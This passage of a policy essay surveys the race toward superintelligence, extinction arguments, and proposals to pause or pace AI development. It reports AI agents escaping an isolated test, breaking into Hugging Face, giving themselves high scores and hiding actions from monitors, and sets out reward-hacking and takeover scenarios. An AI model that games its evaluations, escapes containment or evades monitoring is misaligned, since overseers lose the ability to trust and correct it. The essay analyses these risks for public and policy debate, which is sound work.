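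By a rough calculation, that $725 billion of spending has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs if the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of roughly $105 billion to $135 billion a year, before subtracting any costs. That falls well short, but OpenAI's revenue is growing quickly, and the four big companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services. An investor could therefore justify the spending by expecting a few more years of rapid growth, even without an intelligence explosion.

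Spending on staff is just as hard to interpret. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Wang had previously warned about nations racing for superintelligence. The laboratory's name suggests that this vision influenced Meta's decision, but Meta also had a disappointing model and plenty of cash, which would have been reason enough to recruit.

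Rivalry between states can also press governments to hurry without any vision of a singularity. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal advises American policymakers to protect their country's lead through close ties with AI companies and rules that support innovation, but he also says that superintelligence is not guaranteed. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, found that the United States still lacked a comprehensive AI strategy. A government that favours speed without having worked out where AI is going probably isn't acting on a detailed theory of the singularity.

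The explanations differ most in which years they fit. Profit explains the spending of 2026 well, but it's a poor explanation for 2010, when DeepMind had nothing to sell, or 2015, when OpenAI began as a non-profit. Venture capitalists do fund strange ideas for ordinary reasons, but the founders' own words and the conference where they found a backer suggest that the vision mattered too. I think it mattered a great deal in getting the leading companies started, and that profit and national rivalry would now keep most of the race going even if every executive stopped believing in the singularity.

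Changes in forecasts could provide better evidence. If the vision drives spending, companies should spend more when superintelligence is forecast to arrive sooner, even if their expected revenue stays the same. METR's November report sharply changed several forecasts, so researchers could check whether spending plans changed too, although the companies already knew much of what METR found.

The most revealing records would show how companies use computing power, their scarcest resource. A company that wants profit will give its chips to paying customers whenever they offer more than its own research is likely to earn, while a company that expects the first superintelligence to decide everything will turn customers away and use the chips to build its successor models. Some of these records exist, since METR examined Anthropic's use of computing power, but the public hasn't seen them.

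## Which dangers do critics say the visions underrate?

Altman and Kurzweil both accept that advanced AI could be dangerous, but their critics think they underestimate how hard it will be to control and how little time anyone will have to correct a mistake. Competition also leaves companies less time to check their work. Some critics expect serious trouble even if AI does exactly what its owners ask.

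### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute is now known. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's methods, every person on Earth will die. Their case has roughly six steps:

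1. AI can become far better than people at almost everything, including science, persuasion and strategy.
2. Developers train AI systems without understanding how the results work.
3. A system trained to succeed at long, difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently.
4. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended.
5. Whatever its goals are, it can achieve more of them if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. It will therefore take control, and people will die as a result.
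6. Developers can't learn from this mistake, because nobody survives it.

Games support the claim that AI needn't stop at human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of the case written with help from Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so progress could be slower in science or politics.

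Few researchers dispute that developers don't understand their systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody decides what each number should do. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares compared this to turning knobs for a year until a machine starts to talk. If the machine then threatens a reporter, nobody can work out exactly why.

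Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain why an AI would end up with goals its developers didn't intend. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and sex rather than a wish to spread their genes. Those tastes helped them leave descendants while sugar was scarce and nobody had reliable contraception. When people gained more options, they invented artificial sweeteners and had smaller families. An AI could likewise behave well while its options are limited, then do something its developers never wanted once it has more power.

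The analogy shows that a training process can produce unexpected goals, but not that it always will. Unlike natural selection, developers can watch a model, change its training and try again. Models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can know what people value without valuing it, and that developers can correct only the faults they see. They compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for as long as they like but can't reach after launch.

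A reader can find each of the six steps in the argument plausible and still think the book's title too confident. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a 0.8^6 = 26% chance of being right, which still means accepting a one in four chance that everyone dies. Even at 95% for each step, the total is only 74%. Yudkowsky has fairly warned that this kind of calculation can make almost anything look unlikely, because people set each number too low and forget other routes to the same outcome.

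### Why optimists disagree

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, has argued with Yudkowsky about this for many years. In a 2010 essay on what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", he agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people. But he argued that AGI won't be picked at random, because people will design it, teach it and live alongside it. In his 2025 response to the book, he added that values and intelligence develop together, so a mind that can reflect deeply on itself is unlikely to keep a trivial goal.

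The point about random minds answers some early arguments well, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a training process that rewards something slightly different from what developers want. The claim about reflection resembles the belief that Yudkowsky held in 1997 and later gave up. Goertzel's version is more modest, because he thinks a lot depends on how people raise the AI. He wants AGI to learn from useful work such as medicine and education, and he doesn't want one company to control it.

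His optimism therefore depends on developers doing this well. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) called the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" but agreed that the risks are real and that developers aren't taking adequate care. He also suggested that people and organisations usually turn bad when they struggle with others over limited resources. AI companies in a race are in such a struggle. He still thinks the good guys usually win, but that is reassuring only if people can recover from the losses.

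The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more detailed account of how control might succeed. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) treats alignment as a technical problem that people could solve, and he divides the work into four parts in the essay behind the talk. Developers make sure that an AI follows instructions in situations where it couldn't do much harm, and check that it isn't just pretending. They then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict it reliably. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

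Carlsmith's plan is a partial answer to the space-probe comparison, because developers could practise almost everything before the stakes became high. But the plan works only if developers can tell an honest system from one that is gaming its tests, and in July 2026 a large group of AI agents gamed their tests on a scale few people had expected.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of new models in an environment meant to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

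METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test would be scored. In Christiano's account, reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks and recognised that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They attacked Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week, they had effectively taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and started giving themselves high scores.

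Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. The two main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. Critics of the AI companies can also point out that OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its agents were behind it, and by then the victim had already gone public.

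The incident is weaker evidence about AI systems' long-term goals. The agents were taking a hacking test, so it isn't very surprising that they hacked something, although nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to get a good score, and Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) notes that none of them tried to exterminate anybody. About 500 agents didn't join in. OpenAI also moved to contain the agents once it knew what they had done, though containing a much more capable system might not be possible.

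The incident supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce goals developers didn't intend. It also shows agents taking control of their own evaluation because that helped them reach such a goal. But a lasting takeover would need lasting goals, and nobody has shown that the agents would have cared about their scores after the test was over.

### Training that rewards cheating

Christiano tried to explain this behaviour in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto on three evenings in November 2026. He helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. He now leads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

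In Christiano's account, training produces models that pursue high scores, and some of them learn to cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties don't reliably solve the problem. For example, a model might pass 60% of its tests by working honestly. Crude cheating would pass 90%, but graders would catch and fail half of those cases, leaving 45%. Subtle cheating would also pass 90%, and graders would never catch it. The penalty makes crude cheating score lower than honest work, so training discourages it, but subtle cheating still scores highest. Christiano reports that models penalised for cheating do sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

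Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which the start-up Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then trained a small program, called a *probe*, to recognise patterns inside a model that go with cheating, and penalised the model when those patterns appeared. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating.

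So far Goodfire has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the best ones. It expects the signals to be clearer in larger models, and it may be right. But training against a probe could teach a model to cheat in ways the probe doesn't recognise, just as ordinary penalties can teach it to fool graders.

Tests may not reveal the cheating that remains. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. This makes it much harder to check that the AI isn't pretending, which is the second part of Carlsmith's plan. Both men still think there is useful work to do, and Christiano describes the current fixes as promising but partial.

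### Could cheating lead to a takeover?

Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can't stop them. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after one. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real figure is much lower, because developers and governments will take some care. But he says he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion.

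In a podcast interview the following week, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If superintelligence then led to a takeover half the time, the risk would be about 17%, so his figures are at least consistent with each other.

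Christiano's scenario begins with another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but involving far more capable systems. People would be the main threat to the systems' scores, because they could correct the scores or switch the systems off. The systems might take over the company that built them, spread through the internet and other companies, and recruit human allies. A government that tried to shut them down would face a confused public. Christiano told his Toronto audience that an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether an AI, a technology company or the government was causing the trouble.

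Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that many people reject this scenario because they don't believe such an incident could snowball. He thinks it could, but he lists several ways it might end sooner. The AI could get its high score and lose interest in further control, it could decide that going further was too risky, or people could notice in time to fix the problem.

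The disagreement is therefore mostly about what goal a high-scoring AI would pursue next. An AI aiming to protect its score forever would have good reason to get rid of anyone who might change it, but an AI aiming only to score well on the current test would not. Present systems don't settle this, because their tests end and their developers are still in charge.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible but thinks writers about extinction treat the world too much like a chessboard. The better chess player will win even if nobody can predict how. But a machine civilisation would need vast amounts of material, which takes a long time to move around the globe. Anyone preparing a synchronised attack on every continent would also find it very hard to avoid notice.

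Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* grants part of this, since an AI that killed everyone at once would lose the people who keep its power stations running. But an AI could wait. If it behaved well, companies would use it everywhere until it did most of the work and advised the people who still had jobs, and by then it might not need to defeat anybody.

Kaveh's objection is therefore strong against predictions of a sudden massacre in the next few years but weaker against predictions of a slow loss of control. Waiting would also be risky for the AI, though, because it would have to hide its intentions for years while researchers improved their methods for looking inside it and developers repeatedly retrained it.

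### When reviews fall behind

Ord lists several ways in which recursive self-improvement could deprive researchers of those years, whether or not growth ever becomes singular.

One danger is that AI may speed up its own development more than it speeds up safety research, discussion inside the company or public understanding. If a thorough safety review takes six months but each generation of AI builds the next in two, three newer generations will exist by the time the first has been reviewed.

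| Month | Newest generation | Built by | Latest generation with a finished review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | People | None |
| 2 | 2 | Generation 1 | None |
| 4 | 3 | Generation 2 | None |
| 6 | 4 | Generation 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | Generation 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | Generation 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 7 | Generation 6 | 4 |

The reviewers never catch up, even if there are enough of them to examine several systems at once. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, the newest system is always eight times as capable as the most recent one to pass review.

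Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later system. If reviewers discover in month 6 that generation 1 has a hidden goal, it will already have built generation 2, which built generation 3, so all three may share that goal. Withdrawing only generation 1 would achieve little, and the company would have to throw away six months of work to be sure the goal was gone.

The company could avoid this by finishing each review before letting a system build its successor. Each round would then take eight months instead of two, so in two years the company would complete three rounds rather than twelve. A rival that skipped the reviews would be nine rounds ahead by then.

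Ord also expects larger jumps between one released model and the next, which would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. The Hugging Face attack was a useful warning because the agents were too weak to do lasting damage. If the next release were vastly more capable, the first attack might do too much damage for society to recover and learn from it.

Finally, faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead of its rival is about 19% more capable. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same three-month lead makes it 5.7 times as capable. Ord thinks this makes it more likely that one winner takes everything.

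In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a large lead also has a benefit, because it lets the leader be more careful. But a lead is worth much less if rivals can steal the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

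Supporters of fast development can answer that AI will speed up the reviews too. If AI reviewers cut the six months to six weeks, every review in the example would finish before the next generation arrived. This answer is good for tasks such as finding bugs, which AI already does well. It is less convincing for judging whether AI can be trusted, because the AI reviewers might share the fault they are looking for. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects people to find large parts of AI development so hard to follow that they will have to rely on AI to check AI. Some checks, such as watching how a system behaves during months of ordinary use, also take time however capable the reviewer is.

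### What if control works?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it to do, people would still face a series of decisions that are very hard to reverse. They reject the common view that people will lose everything if they fail at alignment and can leave all their other problems to AI if they succeed.

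Critics mainly worry that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less, while people still needed as long as ever to think, argue and vote. At ten times its historical speed, the Manhattan Project would have taken about three and a half months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Governments agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If technology moved ten times as fast and diplomacy didn't, 230 years' worth of inventions would arrive during negotiations that took that long.

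Some of those inventions would be weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of drones. Kurzweil is right that AI could strengthen defences too, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness. A defence, such as a vaccine that has to reach billions of people, may also take much longer to build and distribute than the weapon took to design.

Power could also become far more concentrated. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, and some regimes have fallen because those people refused to obey. A ruler with enough AI systems could do without most of them. Better alignment makes this danger worse if it means only that AI obeys whoever owns it. An AI that refused to help with a coup would be safer, but developers would have to decide in advance which orders it should refuse, and they might give such orders themselves.

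A government of this kind might then last indefinitely. A dictator's successors often change course, but AI systems don't grow old, and one that a dictator had trained to enforce his rules could go on enforcing them long after his death. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this *lock-in*, and they worry about well-meant decisions too. For example, people may have to decide early on what rights to give digital minds and who owns resources in space, and whoever benefits from the first answer will resist changing it.

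MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some of these problems to an aligned superintelligence, which could draft better treaties, design defences and warn people about their mistakes. But they see three kinds of exception.

- **Some problems arrive first.** A terrorist or a would-be dictator may need only a system somewhat better than today's, so the attack could come before there is any superintelligence to prevent it.
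- **Some opportunities disappear.** Countries might agree to share the benefits while none of them knows who will be ahead. After one of them has won, it has little reason to sign.
- **Good advice may go unused.** Leaders who don't trust an AI, or who dislike its answer, can ignore it, and people without access to it can't benefit from it at all.

By this reasoning, people could safely wait to decide who owns distant galaxies, as long as nobody can claim them in the meantime. But they would need to set the rules about who commands the first very powerful systems beforehand, because those rules determine who will ask the AI for advice.

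Much of this depends on the pace of change. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to change the economy, institutions will have time to adjust, and rushing into permanent rules would be unwise. The concern about concentrated power is more robust, because it doesn't require superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and considers the people who control AI the real danger. Governments can already use AI for mass surveillance.

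### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they describe different events. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given several figures. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that 10% over 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, but that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

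| Who | Event | Period or condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Hinton, as advice to governments | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years | 10% |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | AI takeover | Within one year | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | If built as fast as possible | About 50% |

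None of these figures comes from counting past cases, because there aren't any. The superforecasters have the best general record, but they did badly on AI in the same tournament. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. That mistake doesn't make them wrong about extinction, but forecasters who thought powerful AI was a long way off had less reason to worry about it, so their 0.4% deserves less trust than it did in 2022.

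Williams is a sceptic himself. He thinks people should demand strong evidence for the claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years, but he knows of no decisive argument against it. He thinks the best objections show at most that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than believers expect. He also thinks governments should take seriously the possibility that the believers are right.

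Even people who share Christiano's fears disagree about the timing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says humanity losing control of its future during 2027 is a realistic possibility, but unlikely. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year rather than just considering it possible.

Some warnings come from people building the technology. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of an AI that improved itself without limits. According to Common Dreams, he urged the industry to question its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He still believed a good outcome was possible, but thought the whole industry would probably have to act differently to achieve it.

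Wang can see systems that outsiders can't, which makes his opinion worth having. But when he warns that AI will soon outperform the best people in nearly every field, he also tells investors that Meta may have something extremely valuable. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with most of the post but noted that Wang didn't propose that Meta slow down or stop, or that the government make it do so.

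## Could AI development be slowed, and would that make it safer?

According to Common Dreams, Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the government to negotiate with China to make the halt international. Amodei thinks a halt is neither possible nor desirable, and wants the whole industry to slow down instead. People who want slower development disagree about what should stop, who should enforce it and when it should end, so a sound objection to one proposal may not apply to another.

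### What would each proposal stop?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban would leave ordinary AI products alone. The statement doesn't name an enforcer or explain how to recognise a forbidden project, which is difficult because nobody can tell before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence. A workable ban has to forbid something easier to measure, so it will also block some harmless projects.

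Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that President Trump could still veto any law on AI development. An American law also couldn't stop work abroad, which is why some campaigners want a global pause.

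The best-known call for a temporary pause, an open letter of March 2023, asked for six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compares studying them for signs of those dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

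Amodei gives three reasons against pausing AI development now: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that excludes China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it weren't.

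### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company, and it would limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. The agency could also block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

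Suppose a rule made companies wait 90 days before using a new model to work on its successor. A company that takes two months to build each model would complete 2.4 rounds of development a year instead of six. If AI cut the building time to a week, the company could complete fewer than four rounds a year instead of 52. The rule would therefore slow development more as building got faster. It would also prevent singular growth, because each round would take at least 90 days.

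Progress could still be dangerously fast, because the rule limits how often a new model can join the research but not how much better each one is. The previous model could keep working during the wait. A company might split one large advance into several small ones so that no single model counts as "much more capable". The exemption also weakens the rule, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better researcher.

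Instead of slowing AI, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that is harder to hack. In a 2023 essay, he called this approach *d/acc*, with the d standing mainly for "defensive". It doesn't require anyone to stop work or enforce a ban, so it avoids most objections to pauses. It should help against terrorists and criminals who use AI, but it offers less protection against a superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses that its human opponents had never considered.

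To address this problem, Buterin proposed adding an emergency brake in January 2025 that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would run only with weekly permission from several international bodies. Each permission would cover every chip, so nobody could use the system to shut down a single rival. But chipmakers would have to build the brake into chips years before it was needed, and older chips wouldn't have it.

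### Fourteen ways a pause could backfire

Near the end of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, and several apply only to certain kinds of pause.

One objection to a pause is that it might come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Christiano, by contrast, thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to slow down sharply later. An early pause can also test whether the mechanisms for slowing development work. To keep public support, though, an early pause should have a specific purpose, such as fixing a security flaw, so that people can see what it achieved.

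Bostrom also worries that if people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, nobody will believe the next warning. This is a good reason to state risks as probabilities, since someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster expects no disaster nine times out of ten.

A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding not to enter the cold water today. Leaders who are neither old nor ill may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may then feel the same. Legislators could require a vote every year or two to renew the pause. That would make a permanent ban less likely, but it would also give opponents regular chances to end the pause before AI was safe.

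Four of the objections concern rivals:

- **Work moves elsewhere.** Less careful developers may carry on in secret or in other countries. This is a strong objection to a long pause in one country. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-year American pause would probably use up the lead. A pause of a few weeks would not.
- **Armies carry on.** A pause that exempts national security could push AI into secret military projects. A law could cover those projects too, although governments would resist. Bostrom thinks a well-verified international ban could avoid the problem.
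- **Governments notice the prize.** Calls for a pause could alert states to AI's strategic importance. By 2026 this had little force, because the American government had already called its AI plan "Winning the Race".
- **Countries cheat, or accuse each other of it.** Either could wreck an agreement or start a conflict. Short agreements limit the damage, since a country that cheats on a three-month pause gains at most three months.

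A pause could also go wrong in domestic politics if badly written rules produce paperwork that slows useful products without making anything safer. Mowshowitz shares this worry because a company could easily game a written risk assessment. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. A rule that forbids a particular training run is harder to satisfy with paperwork.

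Bostrom thinks a pause could cause a recession and make people fight harder over what is left. An abrupt halt to data-centre construction might well cause a recession, given how much money companies have committed. A halt to training new models would do less damage, because companies could keep selling the models they have, and most businesses have barely begun to use them.

The campaign for a pause might make some people violent and public debate more polarised. Campaigners can reduce this danger by rejecting violence, but they can't remove it. Opponents of a pause can create the same danger, as Andreessen did when he described delay as murder. Bostrom also fears that AI companies would unite to play down the risks. Some donors have funded campaigns against strict laws, but in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly supported a slower pace, roughly the opposite of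 what he feared.

A pause also prolongs our exposure to the dangers of existing AI and to other threats that better AI could help reduce, but this added risk is limited. If those dangers together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a one-year pause reduces the overall risk of extinction if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Bostrom warns that the machinery needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres doesn't require a police state, but monitoring every home computer might. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports a related complaint from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores how to align the officials who could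 shut it down. Courts, published decisions and limited terms would help, as they do with other regulators. However, officials would have to watch smaller and smaller computers the longer a pause lasted.

### Would computing power pile up?

Bostrom's remaining objection, which critics of a pause use most, is that a pause can create an *overhang* of unused capacity. If companies stop training large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, this capacity builds up, and companies can use it all at once when the pause ends.

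Suppose the computing power available for a training run doubles every year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. After a three-year pause, the next model could use

2³ × 3³ = 216

times as much effective computing power as the last one. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level in steps, and could have learned from each model before training the next.

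The pause doesn't make AI more capable on any given date than it would otherwise have been. The danger comes entirely from the size of the jump, which regulators could reduce by lifting the pause gradually. If they allowed a sixfold increase every six months, companies would take 18 months to use up the overhang. The pause would probably also make the jump smaller by reducing spending on chips, since companies buy many of them to train new models. Very short pauses hardly create the problem, since six weeks adds about 23% at these rates.

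Algorithms are harder to restrict than chips. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold every year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1,000 in ten years. By then, a limit on large data centres would stop very little. This is Bostrom's extreme case, in which a pause lasts until people can build superintelligence on ordinary computers and nobody can govern it. It is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into algorithms, although that would mean policing what people may study and publish. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause of decades that covers only hardware, but a weak one to a pause of a few months.

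### Would an explosion happen anyway?

Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that slowing AI development can't do much about an intelligence explosion. If there is a level of ability at which an explosion begins, AI will reach it sooner or later. Halving the rate of progress would move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Smith thinks people might slow progress if they were scared enough, but he doesn't believe they could stop it completely. Once the explosion began, alignment research would immediately fall behind.

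Smith calls a delay of two to five years small, but it could matter a lot. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a two-year delay lowers the risk to about 40% and a five-year delay lowers it to about 30%. Smith could reply that methods developed on today's models may fail on the very different systems that would appear during an intelligence explosion. That is possible, since nobody knows how well the methods would carry over.

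He also treats pacing as a way to postpone the explosion. A waiting period between generations would slow the explosion itself, if governments could enforce it. His claim that nobody could enforce a complete halt rests partly on Vinge's 1993 argument against bans. But making the most advanced chips now requires machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, so a few governments could restrict new supplies. They would still have to deal with the chips already in use.

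Smith also doubts that an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid but steady progress already under way, which he expects to make AI superhuman in most fields within relatively few years. He accepts that pacing might help alignment research keep up with steady progress. If steady progress is the more likely danger, pacing is more useful than his main argument suggests.

### What companies and governments tried in 2026

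In July AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei later used the same phrase for his essays. The letter did not stop any development. OpenAI first paused after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

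OpenAI stopped *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security rules caused significant costs and delays to research. The extra monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

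The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. Meanwhile, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

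Outsiders could check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said on 22 October that they had not verified the fixes.

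In his September essay, published between the two pauses, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help, since some agreements between competitors may otherwise be illegal. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

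Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it wouldn't slow self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. The US and Chinese governments were unenthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins" and that Beijing called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

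At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a form of self-policing. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November. On 30 November Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't require either country to stop any work.

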